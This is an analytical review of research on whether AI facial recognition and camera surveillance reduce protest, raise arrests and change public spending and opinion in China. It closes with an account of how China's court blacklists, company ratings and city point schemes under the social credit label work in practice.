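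Beraja and colleagues also repeated the test separately for the three types of unrest in their news data: protests, public demands and threats. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI stock cuts the effect of weather on protests by about a third. For public demands, the cut is between 5% and 10% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For threats, it is a third or more, but the estimates are too imprecise to be much use. This pattern makes sense if the software works by identifying people in public places, because someone can issue a demand in writing without passing a camera.

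### Ruling out other explanations

Protests in prefectures with a large AI stock may be less sensitive to the weather for reasons other than AI. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations by replacing the police's AI stock with another variable and checking whether β₃ was still negative.

The researchers also tested whether the quality of local government could explain the result, since well-run governments might both adopt new technology early and give residents less to protest about. If so, AI bought for other purposes should also appear to reduce unrest. For contracts from public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools, the estimate was −0.044 (standard error 0.030), which is much smaller than the estimate for police contracts and not statistically significant.

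This check makes it less likely that good government explains the result, but the police estimate is too imprecise for the check to be conclusive. The proper comparison is between the two estimates, which differ by about 0.18. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so the difference isn't statistically significant either.

Past unrest could also distort the test, since it leads police to buy AI and may change how residents behave later. Frightened or exhausted residents might stay home under conditions that once would have led them to protest. Replacing the AI stock with the previous quarter's unrest gave an estimate of −0.011, with a standard error of 0.019. This check is more convincing than the one with hospitals and banks because the estimate is both small and precise.

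Ambitious officials might buy facial recognition and also suppress protest by other means. To test this, the researchers scored each prefecture's leader on the chance of promotion, using age, time in office and rank. Again, they found that this had no noticeable effect on how protest responded to weather. They also added police hiring to the original equation, in case prefectures with more AI had also recruited more officers. This left β₃ almost unchanged, at −0.272.

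### Cameras with and without software

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. When Beraja and colleagues replaced the AI stock with the stock of high-resolution surveillance cameras, the estimate was slightly positive (0.057, with a standard error of 0.079). If surveillance worked mainly because people saw cameras and stayed away, the cameras should have reduced unrest even without facial recognition.

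The researchers then multiplied the stock of cameras by the stock of AI to see whether the two work better together. A one-standard-deviation increase in this combined measure cut the effect of weather on protest by 62% to 70%, depending on the controls. They conclude that cameras make facial recognition more effective, as expected, since the software needs clear images.

In average weather, 1 SD more of the combined stock goes with 0.246 SD more unrest, or about 4.6 extra events. The combined stock goes with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.246 / 0.569 = 0.43 SD more favourable than average. The positive association in average weather probably arises because police bought cameras and software where they already had the most trouble, and the prefecture fixed effects did not remove the whole difference, rather than because the technology causes protest.

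The case that cameras and software reinforce each other is also weaker because the equation includes the product of the AI and camera stocks but not each stock separately. A prefecture with a huge AI stock and a moderate number of cameras scores highly on the product, so the estimate could partly reflect the AI alone. To isolate the benefit of combining them, the equation would need to let the effect of weather vary with the AI stock, the camera stock and their product at the same time.

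### What could still be wrong

The weather is close to random, but the AI stock is not. Prefecture fixed effects remove lasting differences in how much unrest places have, but not differences in how strongly unrest responds to weather. Police in rich cities probably have larger AI stocks, and protest in those cities may depend less on the weather because people can travel easily or because their disputes are of a different kind. The equation controls for how output affects the amount of unrest, but not for how it changes the effect of weather. Adding the product of weather and output would be a simple test of this explanation.

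AI stocks also grew over time, as police signed more contracts almost every year from 2013. If the link between weather and recorded unrest weakened over the same period for some other reason, the equation would attribute the change to AI. The check on hospitals and banks partly addresses this problem, because their AI stocks also grew but were associated with a much smaller change.

The weather measure creates a less obvious problem. The researchers had to use past unrest to work out which weather favours it, and they note that this part of the analysis draws mainly on prefectures with small AI stocks. A formula fitted to one group of places usually predicts less well elsewhere. If prefectures with large stocks have a different climate, for example, the formula would predict unrest there less accurately even if the police never used the software, and that would look like suppression in the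 test.

News coverage may also change with repression. The unrest data come from news reports, so they will show a decline if reporters stay away or witnesses stop talking to them. Police can use cameras to follow journalists as well as protesters. Beraja and colleagues respond that their results are similar for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity, which would be surprising if censorship were responsible. But the estimates for protests and demands are not very similar. The effect is stronger for protests, as one would expect if facial recognition deters them, and also if the government works harder to keep them out of the news.

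Some unrest may have moved from heavily watched cities to neighbouring prefectures. If so, it would fall in one place and rise in the other, and the gap between them would exaggerate the technology's effect on the country as a whole. Cities with large stocks of AI may also have adopted other methods at the same time, such as electronic monitoring of the grid workers who watch households. The Population Studies and Training Center says this monitoring reduces protest on its own.

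These problems make the estimated cut of a quarter suggestive evidence rather than a firm measurement. Beraja and colleagues write in their abstract that AI innovation "entrenches the regime", but they say in a footnote that they do not claim China has "yet" achieved its political stability mainly through AI. They claim that AI supplies one component of the state's capacity to coerce. That claim concerns local unrest, and the study does not test whether the regime has become less likely to fall.

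### Deterring a crowd or finding its organisers

If cameras do little without software, facial recognition probably reduces protest more through what police can find out than through what protesters can see. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, the conference paper that counts cameras in street photographs, develops this distinction. A visible camera can make people restrain themselves or move out of view, which the paper calls "disciplinary power". Facial recognition can identify the person in an image, so police can reach an organiser before a crowd forms. This is preventive repression, or action against opponents before they mobilise.

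Suppose workers plan to demand unpaid wages outside a factory gate. If the gate has ten cameras but no facial recognition software, the workers may gather around the corner instead, and the city will have just as many protests. If the software identifies three people who met at the gate the evening before, police can visit them at home, and the protest may not happen at all.

Chinese authorities want surveillance to do more than visibly deter protest. *An Invisible Cage* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022) describes software that searches records of people's daily activities for patterns and aberrations, "promising to predict crimes or protests before they happen". This promise is not evidence that the software works, and predicting a protest is harder than recognising a known face.

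*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* compares deterrence with preemption. It links its map of cameras to records of which cities had bought facial recognition and to the 136,330 protests in CASM, a dataset built from Weibo posts. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Camera density alone was not reliably linked to the number of protests.

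Cameras did make a difference on a much smaller scale. In the most heavily monitored places, there were fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras, but not further away. There were also signs that some protests had moved to between 200 and 400 metres away. The study found no effect beyond 400 metres.

Movement of this kind is hard to detect because the protests spread over a larger area. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres, while the ring between 200 and 400 metres covers three times as much. If every protest that leaves the circle moves into the ring, the number per square kilometre rises in the ring by only a third as much as it falls in the circle. Even if the ring shows only a weak increase, all the missing protests could have moved there, which would fit the absence of any reliable effect on the city's total.

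Even if cameras reduced protest only nearby, that might be useful to a government, because a crowd outside the party headquarters attracts more attention than the same crowd on a side street. But a local effect would not support the claim that cameras make people less willing to protest.

The street-image study broadly agrees with *AI-tocracy*. In both, facial recognition is associated with less protest, cameras alone have no city-wide effect, and the software appears to work best where there are many cameras. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the two studies measure protest and cameras so differently. *AI-tocracy* counts unrest reported in the news and cameras bought by police, whereas the street-image study uses protests from social media and cameras visible in photographs.

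### Why cameras may deter thieves but not protesters

Cameras do seem to reduce crime in China. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crime in Chinese cities fell faster between 2014 and 2019 where surveillance networks were denser. The decline was greater for crimes that happen in public view.

Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, so the researchers used the presence of local camera manufacturers before the installation programme as an instrumental variable. A local manufacturer makes cameras easier to obtain. The method assumes that these manufacturers affect crime only through cameras. That assumption would fail if, for example, cities with electronics factories also had faster-growing wages and crime fell as a result.

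A plausible explanation for the lack of a city-wide effect on protest is that thieves and protesters want different things. If the finding is right, the cause cannot be that Chinese cameras are broken or that nobody notices them. A thief wants to remain unseen, so a camera makes theft much less appealing. People who block a road over unpaid wages usually want officials to see them, and many are willing to be recognised as one face among hundreds. Their main fear is that police will single them out, which depends on whether the police identify them and what the police do next.

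### From association to cause in the street-image study

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* finds that cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, but this is only an association, and those cities may differ from the rest in many other ways. The most familiar source of bias is that police buy the software after unrest, which would make cities that have it look more prone to protest. The software's true effect could therefore be larger than the association suggests.

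Other biases work in the opposite direction. Weibo may have lost users sooner in the cities that bought facial recognition, which would make protests in CASM seem to fall fastest there. Those cities may also have had more money to settle wage disputes before anyone protested. Without a source of variation like the weather, it is hard to know which of these biases is larger.

The results for individual streets are somewhat easier to interpret, because they compare places within a few hundred metres of each other. Police tend to put cameras where they expect crowds, such as outside government offices, so finding fewer protests near them is notable. But those places may also have guards and barriers, which could keep people away even without cameras.

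The protests in CASM end in June 2017, so any photograph taken after that date could show cameras that officials installed in response to the protests. A stronger test would use dated photographs to follow the same streets before and after cameras appeared, and compare cities that already had facial recognition with cities that bought it later. If cameras deter protest by identifying people, new cameras should reduce a city's total number of protests only where the police already had the software. Elsewhere, they should only move protests to nearby streets.

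## Effects on arrests, public spending, compliance and public support

If facial recognition prevents protest by leading police to organisers, arrests should rise as protests fall. A government that fears protest less may also change how it spends money and treats the rest of the population. Most evidence on these effects comes from systems older and simpler than facial recognition.

### Buying off everyone or arresting a few

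*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) presents a theory of how better information changes a ruler's choice between repression and co-optation, which means winning support or acquiescence with public goods, jobs or favours. The theory divides a regime's opponents into a few radicals, who are willing to organise a protest, and many moderates, who might join one. A successful protest needs both groups, so a ruler can prevent one by either removing the radicals or keeping the moderates content.

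Removing the radicals is difficult because people hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent. Police who can't identify the radicals have to arrest widely, which harms the economy, angers bystanders and can split the elite. Bribing the radicals also works badly, because they demand a high price and may later protest anyway, or the ruler may stop paying. The ruler therefore spends on welfare and other benefits that reach everyone, which deprives the radicals of followers without winning them over.

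Surveillance makes radicals easier to find, which can make repression cheaper than welfare. Suppose a county of 500,000 people can keep its moderates content with welfare costing 100 yuan per resident, or 50 million yuan a year. Its police could instead detain the 40 most active organisers, at 20,000 yuan per detention. If the police would have to detain 5,000 people to catch those 40, repression costs 100 million yuan and welfare is cheaper. If surveillance narrows the list to 100 suspects, repression costs 2 million yuan, and the county no longer needs most of the welfare.

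Xu therefore predicts that surveillance raises targeted repression and lowers spending on the general public. If governments instead used surveillance mainly to find and remove grievances, welfare spending should rise in places at risk of unrest. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar revenues, because rulers with such revenues can buy support more freely.

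### Security spending in Chinese counties

Xu tested these predictions on about 2,860 Chinese counties and city districts. County governments are suited to this test because they pay for both local policing and welfare, and their leaders' careers depend on keeping order. The surveillance came from the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that the central government began funding in 2001.

The spending data run from 1994 to 2007. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing the project's first phase. Xu compares counties in those prefectures with counties in the other 280 or so, which finished later. Using difference-in-differences, Xu estimates that a completed system raised county spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6%. Comparing counties that spent similar amounts the year before gives an estimate of 3.6%. Xu treats these figures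 as upper and lower bounds because the true effect should lie between them if either method's assumptions hold. A third estimate, which gives more weight to comparison counties whose earlier spending had followed the same path, is 6.9%.

The main weakness is that Xu identifies completed systems by awards from the ministry, and police chiefs who could win an award may also have been good at winning larger budgets. The data also cover only two years after completion, and much of the gap opened in the second year. Security spending is an imperfect measure of repression because it also pays for ordinary policing.

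### Arrests of activists

Arrest records measure repression more directly. Xu used a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission, which draws on human rights organisations' lists. It contains 4,531 usable detentions from 2006 to 2017, 82% of them for political offences such as speech or association.

Xu studied the project's second phase, which added street cameras. Officials installed them in about 50 pilot counties by 2008, another 130 by 2010 and another 470 by 2012. On average, each pilot county then detained about 0.095 more activists a year than it otherwise would have, or 0.084 by an alternative method. The effect is large relative to the average of 0.13 detentions per county per year, but it amounts to about one extra recorded detention per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties.

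Two checks support a causal interpretation. Before 2012, detentions followed almost the same path in the last group of pilot counties as in the other counties, and earlier arrests did not predict which counties the government chose. The result also holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, although the lower estimate halves to 0.042. But the database includes only detentions that activists abroad heard about. If they hear more easily about detentions in the cities that received cameras, and that advantage grew over the period, some of the rise may reflect better reporting.

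By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The other counties had probably also caught up through the Sharp Eyes programme. These explanations have different implications for how long surveillance helps a regime, and Xu's data are not enough to distinguish between them.

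### Less for everyone else

To see whether repression replaced co-optation, Xu estimated the effect of the first phase on four parts of the county budget:

| County spending | Effect (million yuan a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +28.8 | 6.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 | 11.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 | 4.3 |
| Education | −4.3 | 11.9 |

Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew in counties with completed systems, but more slowly than elsewhere. This fits the theory that county leaders decided they could safely neglect the public. But the analysis holds each county's total spending constant, so extra money for the police has to come from something else, and leaders may simply have had less left for welfare and agriculture.

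Xu replies that the three reductions add up to about 60% more than the increase in security spending, so paying for the police cannot account for all of them. But the difference is about 16 million yuan, with a standard error of about 18.5 million if the errors in the four estimates are independent. The data are therefore compatible with a county cutting welfare only to pay its police.

The evidence on public goods is also mixed. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected and produced 4.7% less grain and about 11% less oil crops. But the numbers of welfare centres, welfare centre beds and school pupils, which seem closer to what the theory is about, did not change measurably. Harvests can fall because a growing town builds on its fields. The figures also leave out city districts, which are more than a third of all the units, although the programme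 put its cameras in cities. Xu's results are good evidence that surveillance raises arrests, and more tentative evidence that it leads governments to provide fewer public goods.

### How much of this was AI

Hardly any of the surveillance Xu studied used AI. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, software that searched websites for keywords, and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. For example, if someone on a police blacklist for petitioning the government booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. This requires a list and a network connection, but no facial recognition. The second phase added ordinary street cameras, and Xu describes facial recognition as a recent addition to them.

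The theory still applies to AI because it depends on how easily police can identify opponents, not on the technology they use. But the effects may differ in size. *AI-tocracy* found that police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, so surveillance AI could reduce the cost of policing, whereas Golden Shield increased it. A government might then arrest more people without taking money from welfare.

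Arrests can rise without protests falling. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* found no reliable link between camera density and a city's total number of protests, but arrests in the pilot counties Xu studied rose after officials installed cameras. Both findings can be true if police used the footage to punish people after a protest.

Xu also suggests that preventive repression makes a ruler less dependent on soldiers to put down crowds, which would lower the risk of a coup. Many regimes have fallen to their own armies, so this would matter greatly for regime survival, but Xu leaves it as a question for future research.

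### Compliance that fades

Surveillance may also affect the many people police don't want to arrest. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied whether it makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday life. Two pilot surveillance projects happened to coincide with two national social surveys, so they could compare people's compliance as the projects took effect. They also did fieldwork to learn how people responded.

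New surveillance significantly increased compliance. Chen and Zhan attribute this to people regulating their own behaviour and watching one another, without direct coercion. The effect then faded as people grew used to the systems and revised their estimates of what would happen if they broke a rule. When officials reinforced the surveillance, compliance did not return to its first peak.

A study that measures behaviour soon after officials install a system will therefore tend to overstate its lasting effect. The weather test in *AI-tocracy* may also be affected, because its measure of AI stock gives a system bought four years ago the same weight as a new one. If the deterrent wears off, the stock poorly measures how closely people feel watched.

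The ability to identify people may not fade in the same way. Someone who has stopped noticing the cameras is just as easy to recognise, and may take fewer precautions. Police could therefore find it easier to locate organisers while the public becomes less obedient.

### When surveillance encourages people to speak up

Citizens may also change their behaviour because they want the government to notice it. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, models a government that doesn't know how serious opposition is and must decide whether to repress. Surveillance gives it information about dissidents and about how people are faring under the status quo. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear. But surveillance can also increase dissent, because people can use it to make their complaints known to the government.

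In Nandong's model, when shared news leads people to speak out at the same time, this distorts what the government learns and lowers the expected level of repression. It can happen even if people have no particular wish to act together. For example, officials in a town with a polluted river might monitor social media. If only a few residents complain, officials may take them for troublemakers and detain them. But if a newspaper reports the pollution, every resident knows that the others have read the report and are likely to complain too, so each has more reason to speak. Officials then see thousands of complaints and learn little from them about who is a committed opponent.

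The result depends on several conditions. People need public information, such as the newspaper report, to coordinate around. They must also have some hope that the government will respond to what it learns, since they dissent to draw its attention to political and economic problems. And they must not expect so much repression that fear outweighs this hope. Nandong concludes that the effect of even advanced surveillance technology depends on how much repression people expect.

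These conditions make the model more plausible for disputes over wages or pollution than for demands to remove the ruling party. Censorship makes the model less plausible because it removes the shared information. Facial recognition may reduce its plausibility further, since a large crowd gives the people who first called for complaints much less protection if police can identify them. The model shows that more surveillance can produce more dissent, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

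### What people think when they learn about political uses

*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users in March and April 2023 about four kinds of surveillance. Everyone first read about its benefits, such as catching criminals and controlling the pandemic. Some then read that the state also uses it to monitor citizens, some that the state uses it to suppress dissent, and some read both. The examples came from Chinese state media. In one, officials had used Covid health codes, which controlled where people could go, to stop citizens from withdrawing their money from banks.

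Respondents rated each tool from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The table gives the average rating across all groups and the effect of reading about both political uses:

| Tool | Average support | Change in support | Change as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.12 | −3% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.14 | −4% |
| Tracking a phone's location | 2.7 | −0.27 | −10% |
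| Analysing what people do on their phones | 2.2 | −0.22 | −10% |

Chen and Zhan's own headline figures are slightly larger, from 4% for public cameras to 12.6% for analysis of phone use. Their model adjusts for respondents' characteristics but excludes almost a quarter of the sample because of missing answers. Since respondents were randomly assigned what to read, the simpler comparison is at least as trustworthy.

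Support for phone surveillance falls most, but the level of support matters as much as the size of the fall. Street cameras remain popular even among people who have just read that the state uses them against dissidents, while analysis of phone use is unpopular in every group. Support for location tracking is close to the midpoint of the scale, so new information could turn a narrow majority into a minority. Chen and Zhan suspect that respondents were especially sensitive about location tracking because they remembered the pandemic restrictions on movement, which had only recently ended.

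They describe their results as evidence of a "resistance threshold", but they measured opinions, and people who express opposition in an anonymous survey may never act on it. The respondents were also young, about 30 on average, and recruited online. *Knowing is disturbing*, which combines another survey experiment in China with 50 interviews, found that learning about digital control greatly reduced people's positive emotions but only slightly increased their negative ones. A regime may therefore lose goodwill without provoking enough anger to increase protest.

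### Safer streets and satisfied residents

Many people in China value cameras for the protection they offer. Ma and colleagues found that crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks. They also link the cameras to a stronger sense of security, longer working hours and greater satisfaction with the government. They estimate that preventing one crime costs about $6,373. At that price, a government could justify the cameras on public safety grounds alone and also use them to watch its opponents at no extra cost.

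Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, matched 22,572 police camera contracts signed between 2013 and 2017 with a national survey of 11,411 people. Long-standing residents felt safer where police had spent more on cameras. Migrants from elsewhere in China did not, unless they had close ties with their neighbours. The association appeared only in cities where people trusted the local authorities, which suggests that cameras do more to reinforce a government's popularity than to create it.

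The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Liang and colleagues report that 10% more spending raises perceived safety by 0.2 units, but the coefficient in their table implies an effect about a hundred times smaller. They also use past protests as an instrument for camera purchases, but a riot can frighten people directly, whether or not the government buys cameras.

Surveillance can also change who answers satisfaction surveys. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* found that people in Kazakhstan who follow foreign media are normally more willing than others to answer questions, but are the ones who stop answering after a reminder of surveillance. If the same happens in Chinese cities with many cameras, surveys there will miss the best-informed residents and overstate approval.

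The safety gains may not extend to other countries either. *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, published by African Arguments, cites a report on surveillance systems in Africa that found little independent evidence that the cameras reduce crime. If cameras don't reduce crime, governments have less to offer the public in exchange for being watched.

### Why a repressive system can still be popular

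Suppose the Chinese estimates all hold in one county of 500,000 people. After the cameras arrive, police detain one additional activist every ten years, and few residents hear of it. The county has 976 hospital beds instead of the 1,000 it would otherwise have had. Residents can't see that shortfall, and if the county had 950 beds the year before, officials can truthfully announce an improvement. Thefts become less common, and residents credit the cameras, which they can see. Most residents could therefore sincerely approve of the system, even though it has made their government more repressive and less generous.

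It is hard to say whether citizens are worse off. Xu concludes that better information for the government harms citizens in dictatorships, but that calculation leaves out any reduction in crime. No study has measured arrests, welfare, crime and approval together in the same places, so the combined effect can only be inferred from separate results.

Digital systems also cause less offence than the methods they replace. In a later experiment with college students in two regions of China, Xu (2023) found that digital surveillance and human informers both deterred political participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to people's trust in one another and to the regime's legitimacy. Unlike informer networks, cameras do not require people to report on their neighbours. This advantage shrinks when police monitor phones rather than streets. Police can learn far more about a person's opinions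 from a phone, and Chen and Zhan's respondents were least willing to accept surveillance there.

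## How China's social credit schemes work in practice

"Social credit" in China is a shared name for blacklists, company ratings, financial records and a small number of city point schemes, which different agencies run with different data. There is no single national score, although popular accounts outside China describe one in which the government uses AI to combine everything a citizen buys, says and does, and shuts people with low scores out of normal life.

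Jeremy Daum, a Yale Law School researcher who translates Chinese laws, has spent years correcting the popular account of social credit, including in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, attributes part of the confusion to translators who turned "credit reporting" into "credit scoring". Politicians then spread the confusion. In October 2018, US vice president Mike Pence described social credit as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, found similar claims in European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including a warning that people whose score falls to 950 face re-education.

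Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, offers its users a rating called Sesame Credit, which can spare them a deposit when they rent something. The rating probably made it easier to believe that the Chinese government scores its citizens, but it is a commercial product, and the government does not use it to rank them.

### The court blacklist

The Supreme People's Court runs the best-known blacklist, which lists people who have not complied with court rulings, typically by failing to pay a debt. Cao (2026) explains in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* that the court has published their names and partly hidden identity numbers online since 2013. It also works with banks and transport authorities to stop people on the list from buying luxury goods or tickets for planes and high-speed trains. Because a court has already ruled against each person listed, the blacklist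 does not need software to judge anyone's character.

The case of Gu, a debtor from the eastern province of Jiangsu, shows both the restrictions and the gaps in them. Gu did not comply with a verdict, so a court froze his bank account and restricted his spending. He could have had the restrictions lifted by paying. Instead, he still bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and took 25 trips abroad. He spent 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) on travel, massage parlours and gifts to people who stream video games. He also linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. The court eventually convicted him of refusing to comply with its verdict.

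Courts added 2.34 million listings in 2025 and removed 2.67 million, according to Huanqiu's *Supreme People's Court: maintaining high pressure on dishonest conduct* (2026). A debtor listed twice is counted twice. That year, courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying rulings, about one for every 525 new listings. Most debtors who evade the restrictions therefore run a much smaller risk of prosecution than Gu's case might suggest.

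New listings fell by about 5% from 2.457 million in 2024 (Zhitong Finance, 2025). A court official called the decline a sign that enforcement and social credit are working. Courts may also have become more selective about whom they list. In the first nine months of 2026, they handled 9.41 million enforcement cases, 10% more than a year earlier (Supreme People's Court, 2026). That increase suggests that people have not become much more willing to obey rulings.

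The court also credits the blacklist with making 18.85 million debtors meet their obligations since the list began. Some of them would have paid anyway. To measure the blacklist's effect, a researcher would need to compare listed debtors with similar unlisted ones.

### Regulators' lists and company ratings

Regulators keep separate lists of people and companies that have seriously broken the rules in the fields they oversee. *Management system for the list of seriously dishonest entities introduced* (Ni, 2026) describes the financial regulator's rules for one of the newest lists. The rules took effect on 1 October 2026 and apply to conduct such as obtaining a loan by fraud or a licence by bribery. The regulator must notify people before listing them and let them respond. After a year, those listed can apply for early removal if they meet three conditions.

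Such a listing can block government funding, tax breaks, public contracts, the sale of shares or bonds, and civil service jobs. These penalties matter most to businesses and professionals. In *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, Brussee, then an analyst at the German China research institute MERICS, describes social credit as fragmented, local and mostly aimed at businesses.

Company ratings cover far more businesses than the blacklists do. In 2026 the tax authority alone rated 54.67 million businesses on how they pay taxes and fees (Liu, 2026, *State Taxation Administration: tax and fee payment credit of business entities improves*). Other regulators have their own ratings, and some local governments have created more.

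In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to standardize government credit ratings of companies. Backer (2026), in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, reproduces the plan with an English translation. Ratings will normally run from A to D, and agencies must publish their rules and update each rating at least once a year. Regulators have until the end of 2026 to eliminate local government ratings that don't follow the national rules for their industry.

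Suppose a chemical factory collects several pollution fines and receives a D in the general government rating. Under the plan, the environmental regulator cannot give it an A in its own rating. Inspectors may visit more often, and a bank may consider the D when pricing a loan. Once the minimum period for publishing the fines has passed, the factory can apply for "credit repair" through the Credit China website, which forwards the application to the agency that imposed the fines. If the agency approves it, officials update the record and rate the factory again.

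*Economic Daily*'s *There is no easy door to credit repair* (2026) explains that credit repair changes a record's status from "not repaired" to "repaired" without deleting the history, so a company may recover its public reputation while officials keep the record.

### Records of loans

China's central bank runs a database of loans and repayments, which lenders use to decide whether to lend and at what price. Daum, writing on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, says this part of social credit resembles credit reporting in many other countries. Lenders may refuse a mortgage to someone who misses payments, but a bad record normally disappears five years after the person settles the debt. In December 2025 the central bank announced a one-time chance for individuals to repair their records (Zhitong Finance, *The one-time credit repair policy provides fault-tolerant correction opportunities for individuals*,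 2025).

The government also runs a platform that gives banks information about small firms, including records from public agencies. By February 2025, banks had lent 37.3 trillion yuan (about $5.2 trillion) through it, according to the State Council (2025). About a quarter of that required no collateral. This gives the social credit system a large economic role, though foreigners know it mainly for punishing people. Many of the firms would presumably have found loans elsewhere.

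### A city that gives its residents points

City point schemes, the best known of which is in Rongcheng, Shandong province, come closest to the popular picture of social credit. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied another well-known example, in a city of a million people that they call "Meritown" to protect its identity. They analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, summarises their work in *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*.

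Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which puts them at level A. There are eight levels, from AAA to D, and 389 rules for moving between them. Of these, 124 reward behaviour and 265 punish it. Some examples from the rules are:

| Behaviour | Effect |
|---|---|
| Helping with Covid control | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Tutoring privately while teaching at a public school | −20 |
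| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Conviction for drunk driving | From AAA straight to B |

A resident who starts with 1,000 points might gain 100 for helping at a testing station during the pandemic. If a member of her residential committee, the neighbourhood body that handles local administration, later reported her for not wearing a mask, she would lose 10, leaving her with 1,090. If she eventually reached an AAA rating, she would get a discount on her heating bill.

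She then takes a complaint about her demolished house to a government office. This is called petitioning, which is legal in China, though local officials often discourage it. Meritown has 71 "severe" offences that immediately lower a person's level, regardless of their points. A quarter of these are political, and about two thirds of those involve petitioning. She can appeal online, but if further offences bring her down to level D, the police will monitor her.

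Liu and Rona-Tas found that existing laws or regulations already punished 66% of the behaviour for which people lose points. The city uses the remaining rules, about 90 of them, to punish people for things the law does not.

The rules also treat groups differently. About 28% of the penalties apply to rural residents and 12% to urban residents, while rural residents are eligible for only 6% of the rewards and urban residents for 48%. Government staff have the most ways to earn points, but they also face the closest scrutiny and can lose points for playing cards at work.

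Liu and Rona-Tas count schemes like this in only 19 of about 330 cities, or roughly 6%. Meritown enrols every adult, while other cities let residents choose whether to take part. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022) reports that local governments had either ended point schemes that went beyond legal duties or restricted them to volunteers.

### From the 2014 plan to the limits of 2025 and 2026

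The central government encouraged this local experimentation and later tried to contain it. The State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) aimed to promote honesty in government, business, society and the courts by 2020. Almost any behaviour can count as honest or dishonest, so local officials had great freedom to decide what to reward and punish. By 2018, 43 city governments had some kind of pilot scheme, a broader group than the 19 with points or similar local systems.

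In 2020 the State Council issued guidance to limit the use of penalties. The National Development and Reform Commission's *National Basic List of Punitive Measures for Dishonesty (2021 edition)* set out 14 permitted measures. Some reduce a person's rights, for example by banning them from leaving the country, holding certain jobs or buying luxuries. Others withhold benefits such as subsidies and awards, or increase inspections. The rest are measures that private organisations may take themselves, such as stricter lending. According to the commission's note on the 2025 edition, agencies may not reduce people's rights in other ways unless a law, regulation or central policy document allows it.

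A companion catalogue limits the records that agencies may use. The commission's note on the *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information (2025 edition)* (2025) lists 13 kinds, including court judgments, licences, official penalties, professional titles and the performance of contracts. Shopping habits, friendships and social media posts are not among them, but if police fine someone for a post, the fine could enter the record as an official penalty.

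The most important recent text on how social credit applies to individuals is *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), issued by the general offices of the Communist Party and State Council. It allows local governments to rate individuals only to help decide whom to reward, and the ratings must leave out private matters and information unrelated to credit. A scheme that took points from petitioners and sent police to watch them would plainly exceed these limits. But the guidance also extends social credit by calling for new blacklists in property, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts.

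In 2026 the commission issued new editions of both lists, still with 13 kinds of information and 14 kinds of penalty, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). Some cities also passed their own rules. In Chaoyang, a city in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, the People's Congress Standing Committee's *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026) define social credit as whether people and organisations meet their legal duties and keep their agreements, so playing cards at work would count only if it broke a law or a contract.

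The 2025 guidance requires a legal basis for any measure that reduces people's rights, which stops an official from inventing a travel ban in an internal memo. But it leaves a large gap by accepting local regulations as well as national laws. A local legislature, which the Party controls, can still write a new penalty into a regulation.

### Fax machines, forms and very little AI

The point schemes mostly involve arithmetic that a spreadsheet could handle. Meritown gets some records from banks and the traffic police, but for everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish, it needs reports from local committee staff. Someone has to see the rubbish, know whose it is and decide to report it. A scheme like this therefore depends much more on the diligence and friendships of local staff than on the quality of its software.

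The national system consists mainly of government records that agencies send to a shared platform. Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'* describes it as a centralised set of administrative data, and Daum and Brussee made a similar point on The Spectator's podcast *Chinese Whispers*. The system records people's dealings with the government, such as permits and licences, and has no connection to the data that shopping and social media companies collect.

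Agencies still struggle to supply even basic records. In its *Task List for Social Credit Work* (2026), the government of Shapotou, a district in north-western China, told its departments to eliminate late and concealed reporting of licences and penalties. This instruction suggests that some departments delay or withhold information. They have good reason to do so if a penalty would embarrass a local company that pays a lot of tax.

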